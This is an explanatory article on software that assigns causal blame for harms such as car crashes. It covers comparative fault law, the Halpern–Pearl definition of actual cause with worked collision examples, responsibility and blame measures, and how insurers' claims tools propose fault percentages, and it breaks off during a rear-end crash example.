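# AI systems that assign causal blame, and how their verdicts can be contested

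## What is decided when a machine assigns blame

Automated blame attribution uses software to work out who or what caused a harmful event and, often, how much of the fault each party should bear. Researchers and companies have applied it to car crashes, quarrels between people, and failed tasks shared by teams of AI agents (programs that work with little supervision). The output may be a name, a written explanation or a set of percentages. The subject draws on injury compensation law, formal theories of causation and machine learning. It also covers ways to challenge a verdict, since a person who is blamed may lose money or an online account.

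Courts and insurers were dividing fault between drivers long before software did. Suppose Hale runs a red light and hits a car driven by Ruiz, who is turning without having signalled. Ruiz's losses come to $40,000. An insurer's program assigns 70% of the fault to Hale and 30% to Ruiz. These percentages, one for each party and adding up to 100, are called a fault split. The split depends on several separate judgements, and Ruiz could accept some of them and dispute others.

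### The questions inside one percentage

Assigning blame involves deciding what happened, such as whether the light had turned red when Hale crossed the line, and whether Ruiz's indicator was off or only hidden from the camera. These questions have answers, though they may be impossible to find. NAMIC (2020), a trade association of American insurers, warned that it is often very difficult to determine exactly what happened in a crash, and expected this to become much harder once cars partly drive themselves.

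The usual test for causation is the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. The Ninth Circuit's *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined*, a model instruction for American juries in employment discrimination cases, explains the test with a crash like this one. To apply it, we change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. If Hale had stopped at the light, the cars would not have collided. If Ruiz had signalled, Hale might have seen the turn coming and braked, and if so the missing signal is also a but-for cause. Under the instruction, a but-for cause does not have to be the only cause or the main one.

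So the test yields an unranked list of causes, and the list is too long. Ruiz's departure time counts as a cause, because leaving home a minute later would also have prevented the crash. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise American common law for judges, deals with this by separating "factual cause" from "scope of liability", the question of which harms a person should be held liable for among those they caused. Someone also has to choose what to compare the act with. If Hale had run the same red light two seconds earlier, the cars would also have missed each other, but nobody would conclude that Hale's mistake was running it too late. The natural comparison is with Hale stopping, and it comes from the traffic code. The test also fails when either of two acts would have been enough alone to cause the harm, a problem that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea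 Pearl tried to fix with a more elaborate definition of cause.

All of this concerns the actual cause, meaning what caused this particular crash rather than what tends to cause crashes. Statistics about unsignalled turns do not show whether the missing signal contributed to this crash.

Breaking a rule is different from causing a crash. If Hale's licence had expired the week before, Hale would have broken the law by driving, but the crash would have happened even with a valid licence. Official findings of responsibility sometimes count conduct that cannot have caused the collision. The Pingdingshan Public Security Bureau, a city police authority in China, has posted draft 2026 amendments to the country's procedure for handling road accidents. Under the draft, police may reduce the responsibility of a driver who flees the scene if others were also at fault, but never to less than an equal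 share. Fleeing happens after the impact, so it fails the but-for test. The minimum is presumably meant to discourage people from driving off.

A driver can be careless without breaking a specific rule. In The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, said the question is what a "reasonable driver" should have done in similar circumstances. A reasonable driver slows down in bad weather, so failing to adjust to a hazard may count against someone. Footage of the cars alone won't settle whether a driver was careless, because that depends on what a sensible person in the driver's seat would have noticed.

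American statutes combine several of these judgements into one number. Washington's *RCW 4.22.015 "Fault" defined* requires whoever compares the parties' fault to consider both the nature of their conduct and the extent of the causal relation between that conduct and the damages. Michigan law requires the same, and also requires the jury's percentages to cover people who contributed to the harm but were not sued, even if they could not have been. Neither statute sets how much each consideration counts. Two jurors could therefore agree on 30% for Ruiz for different reasons, one because not signalling is a small lapse that contributed a lot, the other because it is a serious lapse that contributed a little.

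The Chinese draft is more helpful because it separates the components when a higher police office reviews a finding. The office must order a new investigation if the main facts are unclear, the main evidence is insufficient, the police applied the wrong law or divided responsibility improperly, or a breach of procedure could have affected the finding. Ruiz has only the figure "30%", and so cannot tell which of these grounds to argue, or whether to look for better footage or a lawyer.

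### What a share of fault costs

Who pays depends on how fault is divided and on which jurisdiction's law applies. Under comparative fault, a claimant's own share of fault reduces the compensation or, past some point, eliminates it. This rule has replaced contributory negligence, under which a claimant who is even 1% at fault gets nothing, almost everywhere in the United States. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart the law firm last updated in June 2026, lists four states and the District of Columbia as still using the older rule, though the District exempts pedestrians and cyclists from it.

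Ten states generally follow pure comparative fault, under which the claimant's share always reduces the payment and never bars it. Others add a cutoff. Under the 50% bar, in ten states, a claimant who is 50% or more at fault recovers nothing. Under the 51% bar, which the firm finds in twenty-five states, a claimant at exactly 50% still recovers half, and one at 51% recovers nothing. Here is what Ruiz would get of the $40,000:

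| Ruiz's share of fault | Pure comparative fault | 50% bar | 51% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $32,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 51% | $19,600 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An increase in Ruiz's share of the blame from 50% to 51% costs Ruiz $400 in California, which has the pure rule, and $20,000 in Texas, which has the 51% bar. Engstrom told The Wall Street Journal that lawyers call this a "knife-edge problem". The argument for the bar is that at some point a person is responsible for their own harm, and it seems odd to make Hale pay Ruiz if Ruiz was mostly to blame. But that argument works only if the percentage is precise near the cutoff, where small errors matter most.

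The rules also change. New York had followed the pure rule since 1975, but the legislature made an exception for car-injury suits from 26 May 2026 (Ferstendig 2026, *New York State Law Digest*). In those suits, a claimant whose fault is greater than the defendant's now recovers nothing. The wording is unclear when there are several defendants. In Ferstendig's example, a claimant is 35% at fault and two defendants are 40% and 25% at fault. The claimant is less at fault than the defendants combined but more at fault than the second one alone, and it is not clear whether the claimant can still collect from that second defendant. Even if a program divided the fault correctly, the parties could still dispute who owes what.

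### Scoring a machine's answer

Developers test a program's figures, such as the 30% for Ruiz, against reference labels. A reference label is the answer they score the program against in a given case, whoever or whatever produced it. For percentages, a common score is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the predicted and reference percentages, ignoring whether each prediction is too high or too low. If the labels for three crashes are 30, 50 and 80, and the program returns 30, 60 and 75, the gaps are 0, 10 and 5, and the mean absolute error is 5 percentage points.

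Tamura and Shin (2026), in *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*, used this measure on models that divide fault based on dashcam frames. A small model they trained for the task was off by 4.9 points on average, against 12.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5 without such training. But their reference labels were percentages that a language model proposed from frames and written descriptions of each crash, so the 4.9 measures how closely one model reproduces another's output. Tamura and Shin acknowledge where the labels came from and warn against treating them as "legal ground truth".

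An average error of that size can also conceal large losses. If the program returns 34% for Ruiz where the label is 30%, Ruiz loses $1,600. If it returns 52% where the label is 48%, the error is still four points, but in Texas Ruiz loses $20,800.

Human labels can record informed opinion, which is worth more than a language model's guess. In *AITP* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), three trained annotators judged each crash video independently, and disagreements went to certified traffic safety specialists. Court verdicts might seem better still, since jurors hear both sides.

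There is evidence that juries adjust their findings of fault to the legal consequences. In *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, Best and Donohue (2012) compared 823 findings by American juries, some from states with the pure rule, where claimants can recover damages however large their share of fault, and the rest from states where a claimant who is more than 50% at fault gets nothing. Juries put the claimant above 50% in 21.9% of cases in the pure-rule states but in only 7.6% in the states with the cutoff. The missing cases seem to have shifted to 50% or slightly below. Juries in the states with the cutoff chose exactly 50% in 20.9% of cases, against 16.0% in the pure-rule states, and 40% to 49% in 19.5%, against 12.1%. The pattern held when Best and Donohue adjusted for the type of claim, the parties and the state's population.

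They think jurors know about the cutoff and adjust their percentages to spare claimants from it. Most of the states in the sample that have a cutoff do let jurors know about it. They acknowledge that some of the gap could instead come from selection, because a person who expects to carry most of the fault has little reason to sue where a cutoff applies. Either explanation is a problem for a developer who wants to use verdicts as labels, since either the percentages or the sample of cases would be skewed. A program trained on Texas verdicts would learn to avoid putting a claimant's fault just above 50% for reasons unrelated to driving, and it would score well against Texas labels for doing so.

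Agreement with past verdicts is evidence that a program can predict juries, but it can't establish that the program is right. The traffic light had a colour when Hale crossed the line, so a finding about it can be checked against a fact. There may be no independent fact to check the fault split against, because Ruiz's 30% did not exist until somebody judged it.

### Challenging a verdict about the past

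Suppose Ruiz thinks the 30% is wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates two things a person might want after an unfavourable automated decision. Recourse means accepting the decision as correct and changing one's situation to get a better one next time, as when a rejected loan applicant pays off a debt and applies again. Contestability starts from the presumption that the decision may be wrong, and means that the person judged can have a wrong verdict reviewed and overturned.

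Researchers have put far more work into recourse, which makes some sense for lending. The bank wants to know whether the applicant will repay, and the applicant can still do something about that. (The applicant may also want to contest the refusal if the bank has the wrong income on file.) But blame is about something that has already happened. Signaling at every turn from now on won't change whether Ruiz was at fault last Tuesday. Freiesleben and colleagues use a similar case, in which a school accuses a student of cheating. A student who didn't cheat needs the accusation withdrawn, and advice on how to avoid it next time doesn't help with that. The same advice could help a student who did cheat avoid being caught.

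Their formal definitions treat the hidden truth as a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the student cheated. That fits the question of whether Hale ran the light, but it fits a fault split less well. To contest the "30%", Ruiz will therefore probably have to challenge the findings and assumptions behind it, such as how the system read the signal or who it assumed had priority. Ruiz can do that only if those findings and assumptions are visible.

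### Deciding, recommending and describing

How much the program's output matters to Ruiz depends on what the insurer does with it. If the insurer pays according to the program's split and nobody looks at the file, the split is the decision. If a claims adjuster reads the split and can change it, it is a recommendation. Other software only describes how the vehicles moved and does not assign fault. Zhou and Zhang put most earlier work on crash video in this group. They want software to allocate responsibility too, and hope it could replace some manual work in routine cases. Tamura and Shin rule out using their own model for automated legal or insurance decisions, and would allow such models only as an aid to human investigators.

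A system meant only to recommend can easily end up deciding without anyone intending it. Tamura and Shin name the risk of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they ought to check it. An adjuster with a long queue and no access to the footage who accepts every proposed split of blame leaves the decision to the program. Human review means reconsideration by a person with both the authority and the evidence to change the verdict, and this adjuster has at most the authority. The difference can affect legal rights. The right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, although the EU's highest court interpreted "decision" broadly in a 2023 case about credit scores.

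A program's description of a crash can also influence who gets blamed. If its summary describes Ruiz as turning "suddenly", an adjuster who never opens the video absorbs a judgement about who should have known better. If the summary puts Hale's car over the line on amber when the light was red, most of the verdict is wrong before anyone assigns percentages of blame.

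## The Halpern–Pearl definition of cause, worked through on road collisions

The but-for test fails when either of two acts would have been enough alone, and when one act causes the harm just before another would have. Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 to handle both situations, and revised it in 2005 after Pearl and a colleague found a counterexample. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) introduced a shorter version, the "modified definition", which is also easier to compute with. Halpern doesn't claim to have proved it right, and writes that the most anyone can do for such a definition is "to show that it is useful".

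### Writing a crash as equations

Hale runs a red light again, and this time hits Dunn, who is speeding. If Hale had stopped, the cars would not have met. If Dunn had kept to the limit, Dunn would have reached the junction after Hale was through it. A structural causal model writes this down as variables and equations. Let R be 1 if Hale runs the light and 0 if Hale stops. Let S be 1 if Dunn speeds and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the cars collide. The crash takes both acts, so the equation is

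C = min(R, S)

and C is 1 only when R and S are both 1. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program: R and S fix C, but C doesn't fix them. If the cars collide for some other reason, such as ice, nothing follows about the light or the speed.

The model doesn't explain why Hale was in a hurry. Variables that get their values from outside the model are exogenous, and variables with their own equations are endogenous. Here R, S and C are endogenous, and one exogenous variable stands for whatever made Hale run the light and Dunn speed. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable, and it determines the values of all the endogenous variables as long as no variable can influence itself through a loop. Only endogenous variables can be causes, so if nobody put the broken streetlight into the model, it can't come out as a cause of the crash, however much it contributed.

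To answer a "what if" question, we override one equation and leave the others unchanged. If we replace Hale's equation with R = 0 and keep S at 1, C becomes min(0, 1) = 0. In this model, Hale's running can be compared only with stopping, because someone chose to give R just those two values.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, an account of the theory for lawyers, Halpern (2018) argues that it is not circular to define causes with a model that already contains causal equations. The equations only describe the effects of interventions, such as what would happen if Hale stopped. Whether Hale's act caused this crash also depends on what everybody actually did.

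### The three conditions

Call the model M and the context u, and write (M, u) ⊨ φ to mean that φ is true in them. Here φ is the outcome, such as C = 1, and ¬φ means that the outcome does not happen. X = x is the candidate cause, which may be one act or several taken together. Square brackets mark an override, so [R ← 0] ¬φ means that the outcome would not happen if we set R to 0. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

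- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2: there is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and a different setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the act and the outcome both happened. AC3 excludes irrelevant details, since otherwise "Hale ran the light and sneezed" would count as a cause of the crash. AC2 extends the but-for test. We change the act and check whether the outcome goes away, but we may hold a set of other facts, W, as they actually were. If W is empty, this is the plain but-for test, so any single act that passes that test is a cause.

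Under the earlier versions we could also imagine those other facts being different, and a further clause ruled out some, but not all, of the absurd results. In one of Halpern's examples, A loads B's gun, B never fires, and C shoots a prisoner dead. The 2001 version makes A's loading of the gun a cause of the death, because we may imagine a world where B fired and C didn't. Under the modified definition we can freeze the fact that B didn't fire but not change it, so A's loading of the gun is not a cause.

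The Halpern–Pearl definition gives only a yes-or-no answer to whether an act is a cause. It could therefore serve as an answer key for testing the causal judgements of language models, but it is little help in dividing responsibility among several causes. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018), which first appeared in 2004, adds a degree of responsibility. The degree is 0 if the act is not a cause. Otherwise it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on the act.

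### Two drivers, two trucks and a bicycle

In the easy case of Hale and Dunn, setting either R or S to 0 makes C 0. W can be empty, so each act is a but-for cause, and since neither act has a smaller part, each is also an actual cause. No other fact has to change, so k is 0 and Hale and Dunn each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

Suppose Marsh's truck drops gravel on a road and Vega's truck drops timber, and either load alone would have blocked the road. Let G, T and B stand for the gravel falling, the timber falling and the road being blocked, with B = max(G, T). If we set G to 0, B is max(0, 1) = 1, so the road stays blocked, and the same happens if we set T to 0 instead. Under the but-for test, neither driver caused the blockage. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

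Freezing facts doesn't help here, because we can only freeze the timber as it actually was, fallen. Setting both G and T to 0 clears the road, so the pair meets AC2. It also meets AC3, because neither load meets AC2 alone. Under the modified definition, the cause is the two loads together, and each load is "part of a cause". Halpern remarks that parts of causes, in this sense, are often what people ordinarily mean by causes.

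Marsh and Vega each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's formula is based on the 2001 version of the definition, under which the gravel is a cause by itself once we imagine the timber staying on Vega's truck. This changes one fact, so k is 1. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2020) restates the measure for the modified definition as 1 divided by the sum of the number of acts in the cause and the number of facts frozen. Marsh and Vega's cause has two acts and nothing frozen, which again gives 1/2. Hale's has one act and nothing frozen, which gives 1.

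The third case is harder. A cyclist has fallen and got clear, leaving the bicycle in the road. Okoro drives over it and destroys it. Lind is a second behind and would have driven over it if Okoro hadn't. Neither brakes. This is preemption, and the but-for test fails because the bicycle would have been destroyed either way.

If the model contains only "Okoro drives on", "Lind drives on" and "the bicycle is destroyed", its equation is the same as for the blocked road, and Okoro and Lind come out alike. To tell them apart we need variables for what actually hit the bicycle. Let O and L be 1 if Okoro and Lind drive on. Let HO be 1 if Okoro's car hits the bicycle, HL be 1 if Lind's car hits it while it is still intact, and D be 1 if it is destroyed:

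- HO = O
- HL = 1 if L = 1 and HO = 0, and otherwise 0
- D = max(HO, HL)

In fact both drove on, so HO is 1 and HL is 0. If we freeze HL at 0 and set O to 0, neither car hits the bicycle and D is 0, so Okoro's driving on is an actual cause. Setting L to 0 leaves D at 1 whatever we freeze, because Okoro's car still hits. Setting both O and L to 0 would also save the bicycle, but AC3 rules out the pair because Okoro's act alone meets AC2. Lind is therefore not part of any cause and scores 0, despite driving exactly as badly as Okoro.

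Okoro's score is less clear. By Chockler and Halpern's count it is 1, because HL keeps its actual value and no fact has changed. But this requires imagining a world in which Okoro's car is out of the way and Lind drives straight at the bicycle without hitting it. Chockler and Halpern allow that one might rule out such a setting as unreasonable. In that case we have to imagine Lind not driving on at all, which is one change, and Okoro's score falls to 1/2. The *Team Plans* formula also gives 1/2, because its count includes freezing HL.

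In the original version of this case, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Halpern concludes from it that a model can show which party caused the harm only if it includes a variable that would have had a different value if the other party had caused it. Lawyers reason the same way when they point to the side on which a bullet entered. For Okoro and Lind, the variable might be whose paint is on the bicycle frame.

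Lawyers also have their own repair for the but-for test, Richard Wright's NESS test. It counts an act as a cause if the act is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. This works for the trucks, since the gravel alone was sufficient. Halpern argues, with an example about poisoned tea and a gunshot, that preemption causes trouble for the test. In the road version, Lind's driving on with a bicycle in the way looks sufficient for the bicycle to end up destroyed. An answer in Wright's style is to add the condition that the bicycle is intact when Lind reaches it. Halpern agrees that this condition matters, but can't see how it makes the set any more sufficient, since the bicycle ends up destroyed with or without it.

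### Votes, and what the number leaves out

Chockler and Halpern introduced their measure with an election that Mr B wins against Mr G by 11 votes to 0. No single vote was decisive, but if five voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for Mr B would have been decisive. So k is 5 and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters scores 1, while the five who voted for Mr G score 0. At 1001–0, each voter scores 1/501. Likewise, if eleven cars are parked illegally in a street where six are enough to block a fire engine, each driver scores 1/6. If there had been only six cars, each driver would score 1.

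The score depends on how many other people's acts would have to change before an act became decisive, not on how large the act was. In a variant that Halpern discusses, one voter controls 1,000 votes, which may be split, and another controls a single vote. If they vote the same way, the person with one vote still scores 1/2, because one change (an even split of the 1,000) would make that vote decisive. In the crash model, S is 1 whether Dunn was five miles an hour over the limit or fifty, and Dunn's score is 1 either way if keeping to the limit would have prevented the collision.

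Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives. One shrinks the score faster, as 1/2^k. Others attach weights to the variables, or count how many different changes would make the act decisive. Some experimental evidence suggests that people assign responsibility roughly as the original measure does, and later work suggests that they also consider how many ways an act could have become decisive.

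### From responsibility to a fault split

Hale and Dunn each score 1, for a total of 2, so an insurer can't use the scores as shares of a payout. Each score measures one act separately, and the scores need not add up to 100%.

The Shapley value is a way to divide something that several parties produced together. To divide the blame for this crash, we start with neither act, add them one at a time, and assign all the blame to the act whose addition causes the crash. If we add Hale's running the light first, there is no crash until we add Dunn's speeding, so Dunn gets all the blame. If we add Dunn's speeding first, Hale gets it. Averaging over the two orders splits the fault 50/50.

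This calculation divides all of the fault for the crash among the listed parties, so the shares depend on who we list. If a broken streetlight was also necessary and the model includes it, the city, Hale and Dunn get a third each. The shares also depend on whether we list acts or people. If Hale's looking at a phone was also necessary, and we list the phone and the red light separately, Hale gets two thirds and Dunn one third. The calculation gives equal weight to every order of adding the acts and ignores how bad each act was. Washington's statute also counts the nature of the conduct, so a 50/50 split covers at most half of what that law requires.

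| Case | Degree of responsibility | Sum of degrees | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale runs the light, Dunn speeds | 1 each | 2 | 1/2 each |
| Marsh's gravel, Vega's timber | 1/2 each | 1 | 1/2 each |
| Okoro hits the bicycle, Lind is a second late | Okoro 1 (or 1/2), Lind 0 | 1 (or 1/2) | 1/2 each |
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 for each of eleven | 11/6 | 1/11 each |
| 6–5 vote, taking the five losing votes as given | 1 for each of six | 6 | 1/6 each |

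The bicycle row shows a problem with using Shapley shares directly. Lind gets half the blame for destroying the bicycle, even though Lind's car never touched it while it was intact. The calculation uses only whether each combination of drivers would have destroyed the bicycle, and Lind alone would have.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe the same kind of mistake in a real tool. Their imaginary bank checks credit scores only for men and turns down every woman. Alice, who has bad credit, is turned down. SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to score each input's contribution to a model's prediction, divides responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit, although the bank never looked at her credit. In the collision example, applying the modified definition first and dividing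 the blame only among the causes it identifies would remove Lind and leave all the blame with Okoro.

### Blame and what the driver believed

The calculations so far have assumed that we know all the facts, and have ignored what the drivers knew. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. To calculate it, we multiply the act's degree of responsibility in each situation the agent thought possible by the probability the agent gave that situation, and add up the results.

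Their worked example is about throwing rocks, and it moves easily to the road. Okoro sees something lying ahead and drives on anyway, thinking four situations equally likely. The bicycle may be wrecked already, in which case Okoro's responsibility is 0. Okoro and Lind may reach it at the same moment, which gives 1/2. Okoro may get there just before Lind, which gives 1 on the more generous count. Or there may be no other car about, which also gives 1. Okoro's degree of blame is

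1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 = 5/8

If we exclude the possibility that Lind drives at the bicycle and misses, the third situation contributes 1/2 × 1/4 instead, and the total is 1/2.

A person's degree of responsibility can differ from their degree of blame. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live round and nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10 if they think every rifle is equally likely to be the live one.

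The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs the formula uses. A driver who never looked at the road did not consider any situation with a bicycle in it, so relative to those beliefs the driver's blame is 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without knowing its side effects, and point out that a lawyer would argue from what the doctor should have known. That is close to the "reasonable driver" standard in American injury law. The formula works with either set of beliefs and gives no rule for choosing between them. It also leaves out intentions, which Chockler and Halpern say is deliberate. A program computing a real driver's blame would need probabilities that cameras do not record.

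### Who chooses the model

Halpern accepts that two people can build closely related models of the same event and identify different causes, and calls this "a feature of the definition". On his view, it rightly shifts the argument to which model better represents the world, as already happens in courtroom arguments about cause.

The choice of model can shift all the blame to one party, as Halpern's forest-fire example shows when applied to the two trucks. The new model adds a variable N, which is 1 if the timber falls and the gravel doesn't, and makes the equation for the road B = max(G, N). For every combination of loads, it gives the same answer as the old model on whether the road is blocked. Both loads in fact fell, so N is 0. If N is held at 0 and G is set to 0, the road is clear. Marsh's gravel is now a full cause, and Vega's timber is not even part of one. By the 1/(k + 1) formula,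 the scores go from 1/2 each to 1 for Marsh and 0 for Vega. A modeller who favoured Marsh could swap the roles of gravel and timber in the new model and reverse the scores.

Halpern defends this as well. In his view, including the extra variable shows that the modeller cares whether the blockage was due to the gravel, and the verdict answers that question. *Graded Causation and Defaults (2013)*, by Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, adds that once somebody has picked suitable variables, there should be an objective fact about which equations are correct, so only the choice of variables remains in dispute. This seems right, but it doesn't help Marsh if the insurer's software includes the extra variable and Marsh sees only the score.

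### What counts as normal

Some verdicts look wrong even with a sensible model. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim survives, but most people would not call the antidote a cause of the survival. The modified definition does count it as part of a cause, just as it does the gravel, because the equations are the same. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard adds the antidote, the same "or" condition as for the gravel and the timber. Reaching different verdicts in the two cases requires something besides the equations.

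*Graded Causation and Defaults* adds a ranking of situations by how normal they are. We can use an imagined situation to show that something is a cause only if that situation is at least as normal as what really happened. A situation with poison in the coffee is less normal than the actual one, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. A situation where both loads stay on their trucks is more normal than the actual one, so the gravel and the timber still count. The ranking also allows degrees of causation. Of two causes, the better candidate for "the" cause is the one we can undo by imagining a more normal situation.

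Much of what counts as normal on the road is already written into law. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a crash. If the belt was weaker than the legal standard, its weakness can be a cause of the death. If it met the standard and broke under extreme force, people blame the circumstances of the crash. Halpern admits that the ranking gives modellers a good deal of freedom, since they can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual situation as more normal than the alternatives. The reply is that the ranking should follow known influences on people's judgements, such as how often something happens and whether it breaks a moral rule or a convention, and that the law supplies many of the norms.

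In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, the philosophers Rosenberg and Glymour call the successive versions of normality a "quagmire" and show that the ranking can produce the wrong answer in a case the modified definition gets right. For Okoro to be the cause, we had to imagine Lind driving at the bicycle and not hitting it, which is hardly normal. The new rule excludes that world, so the cause becomes Okoro and Lind together. Halpern's answer for the original rock-throwing case is that the imagined world "does not seem so abnormal". Rosenberg and Glymour think this assumes what the theory needs, and it's hard to disagree when the story stipulates that Lind would have hit the bicycle.

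Rosenberg and Glymour also give an example that needs no ranking. A gang leader shoots a victim, and so does an obedient henchman, who shoots exactly when the leader does. Either shot alone would have killed. Under the modified definition, the leader's act is a cause because neither would have fired without it, but the henchman's act is not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour find this morally intolerable, although they grant that the same answer is right for a machine, where a mechanic should replace the part that made the other one fail. They hope the theory never reaches the courts.

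A partial fix is to add separate variables for "only the leader's bullet hits", "only the henchman's hits" and "both hit". If the first two are held false and the henchman doesn't shoot, the victim survives, so the henchman becomes a cause. The same device shifted the blame between Marsh and Vega, and whether the henchman is a cause now depends on whether somebody thought to use it.

### Searching for causes by computer

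To show that Okoro is a cause, we had to find the right fact to freeze, and a program has to search for it. With three other variables that might be frozen, there are 2³ = 8 sets to try, and with thirty there are more than a billion. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single act is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every instance. The earlier versions of the definition are harder still in general.

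Causes are easier to check in some kinds of model, such as fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show how component failures combine into the failure of a system. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that checking a cause in a fault tree takes polynomial time under the modified definition, so the work grows manageably with the size of the tree. Under the two older versions, the same problem is NP-complete. Hale's crash and the blocked road would fit an ordinary fault tree because they use only "and" and "or". The bicycle collision would not fit because it also needs "not", since Lind's car hits the bicycle only if Okoro's does not.

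Dividing blame requires finding all the causes, not just checking one suspect. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives the first method guaranteed to list every actual cause and nothing else. The method starts from the outcome not happening and works backwards through the equations, collecting the combinations of values that would have led there. It can then look up whether changing a given act, with certain facts held fixed, produces one of those combinations, without trying every alternative value. The experiments used random models of up to 15 variables. In the worst case, the computation required still grows exponentially.

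Other researchers give up the guarantee to handle larger or messier models. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, keep only the most promising changes at each step of the search. Their program needs a way to check whether the outcome still happens after a given change, but it doesn't need the equations. The check could use a simulator or a physical system that someone can run again, much as developers re-run a failed task with one AI agent's step altered. The program can handle chance and variables with more than two values. For each kind of problem, though, someone has to write a rule that estimates how close a change has come to preventing the outcome.

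Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample sets of frozen facts and measure how often a randomly drawn set reveals the dependence, rather than whether any set does. This gives a graded score. In a small artificial model that included overdetermination and preemption, the score agreed with the modified definition's verdicts on all ten checks. The method also kept working at sizes where exact listing could not finish within 60 minutes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is above zero exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. However, sampling can miss a cause if only one rare set of frozen facts reveals it.

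A collision between two cars needs few variables, so a program could check every possibility. Finding the equations is harder. Woydt and colleagues take them as given, and Urbaniak and colleagues, who fit theirs to data, concede that many different mechanisms can fit the same data equally well. Dunn's score of 1 depended on the claim that, at the legal speed, Dunn would have arrived after Hale had cleared the junction. If a difference of a few metres on the reconstruction diagram meant that Hale's car would still have been there, speeding would no longer count as a cause and Dunn would score 0.

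## Claims software that proposes a percentage of fault

A claims adjuster is the insurance employee who investigates a claim and settles it. After a car accident, the adjuster has to assign each driver a percentage of the fault, using a police report, photographs and the drivers' conflicting accounts. Companies have sold software for this job for at least twenty years. Claims Journal's *ISO Makes Available Liability Advisor for Accident-Related Liability Claims* (2005) announced an early version from ISO, an insurance data firm now owned by Verisk. Verisk's current product, Liability Navigator, has a module for assessing fault in accidents.

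### From a recorded statement to a suggested range

According to Verisk's *Decision Intelligence for Smarter Claims Outcomes*, a brochure from May 2026, the module takes the adjuster through questions that depend on the type of accident. The adjuster can upload a driver's recorded statement instead of typing in the answers. The software transcribes it, translates it if the driver spoke Spanish, and extracts the answers that bear on liability. It also draws the scene, with the points of impact, and displays the section of the state's vehicle code that affects a question beside that question.

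Verisk describes the output as a suggested range of liability, with points for and against that the adjuster can use when negotiating with the other driver's insurer. SoftwareOne, an online marketplace that lists the product, advertises "precise liability percentages". A range seems the better description, because the evidence about a crash rarely supports a single number.

Verisk does not publish how its software turns the answers into a range. Experts might have set a weight for each answer, or a statistical model might have learned the weights from old cases. The difference matters to anyone challenging the result, because an expert would have had a reason for choosing a weight, while a learned weight may not come with one.

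Verisk advertises that the tool compares each new claim with the insurer's earlier claims and with industry data. An older Verisk brochure, *Liability Navigator*, lists the features the tool matches on, such as the type of injury, the number of injuries and the claimant's age. These features help to price an injury but have little to do with who was at fault. If an adjuster offered Ruiz $28,000 for an injury, the past claims would probably have shaped the $40,000 estimate of the full loss, and the questions about the accident would have shaped the 30% deduction. Ruiz would need different arguments to contest the estimate and the deduction.

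Shift Technology, a French company that sells AI to insurers, starts from the documents instead of a questionnaire. According to its brochure *Shift Coverage & Liability*, the company's AI agents read the drivers' statements and the police and witness reports, work out which duties each driver owed and breached, and apply the state's negligence law. They revise the fault estimate whenever a new document arrives and suggest what evidence to get next. The brochure's sample screen shows the finding "Claimant ran red light" with suggestions to request the signal timing data and obtain a witness statement.

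That is good advice for a case like Hale's, where the verdict depends mostly on the colour of the light. But the adjuster has an estimate before the timing data arrives, and may use that estimate to settle a small claim. The brochure also says the system learns from insurers' feedback. A claimant who thinks an estimate is wrong has no equivalent way to correct it.

### One rear-end crash, two methods

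Costa slows down on a wet road in Ontario with one brake light out, and Pell drives into the back of Costa's car. Ontario's *Fault Determination Rules* (1990) require insurers to match a crash to one of a list of described situations, most with a diagram, and to use the percentages of fault given there. Section 6 covers a car struck from behind by another in the same lane. If the front car was stopped or moving forward, its driver is not at fault and the driver behind is 100% at fault.

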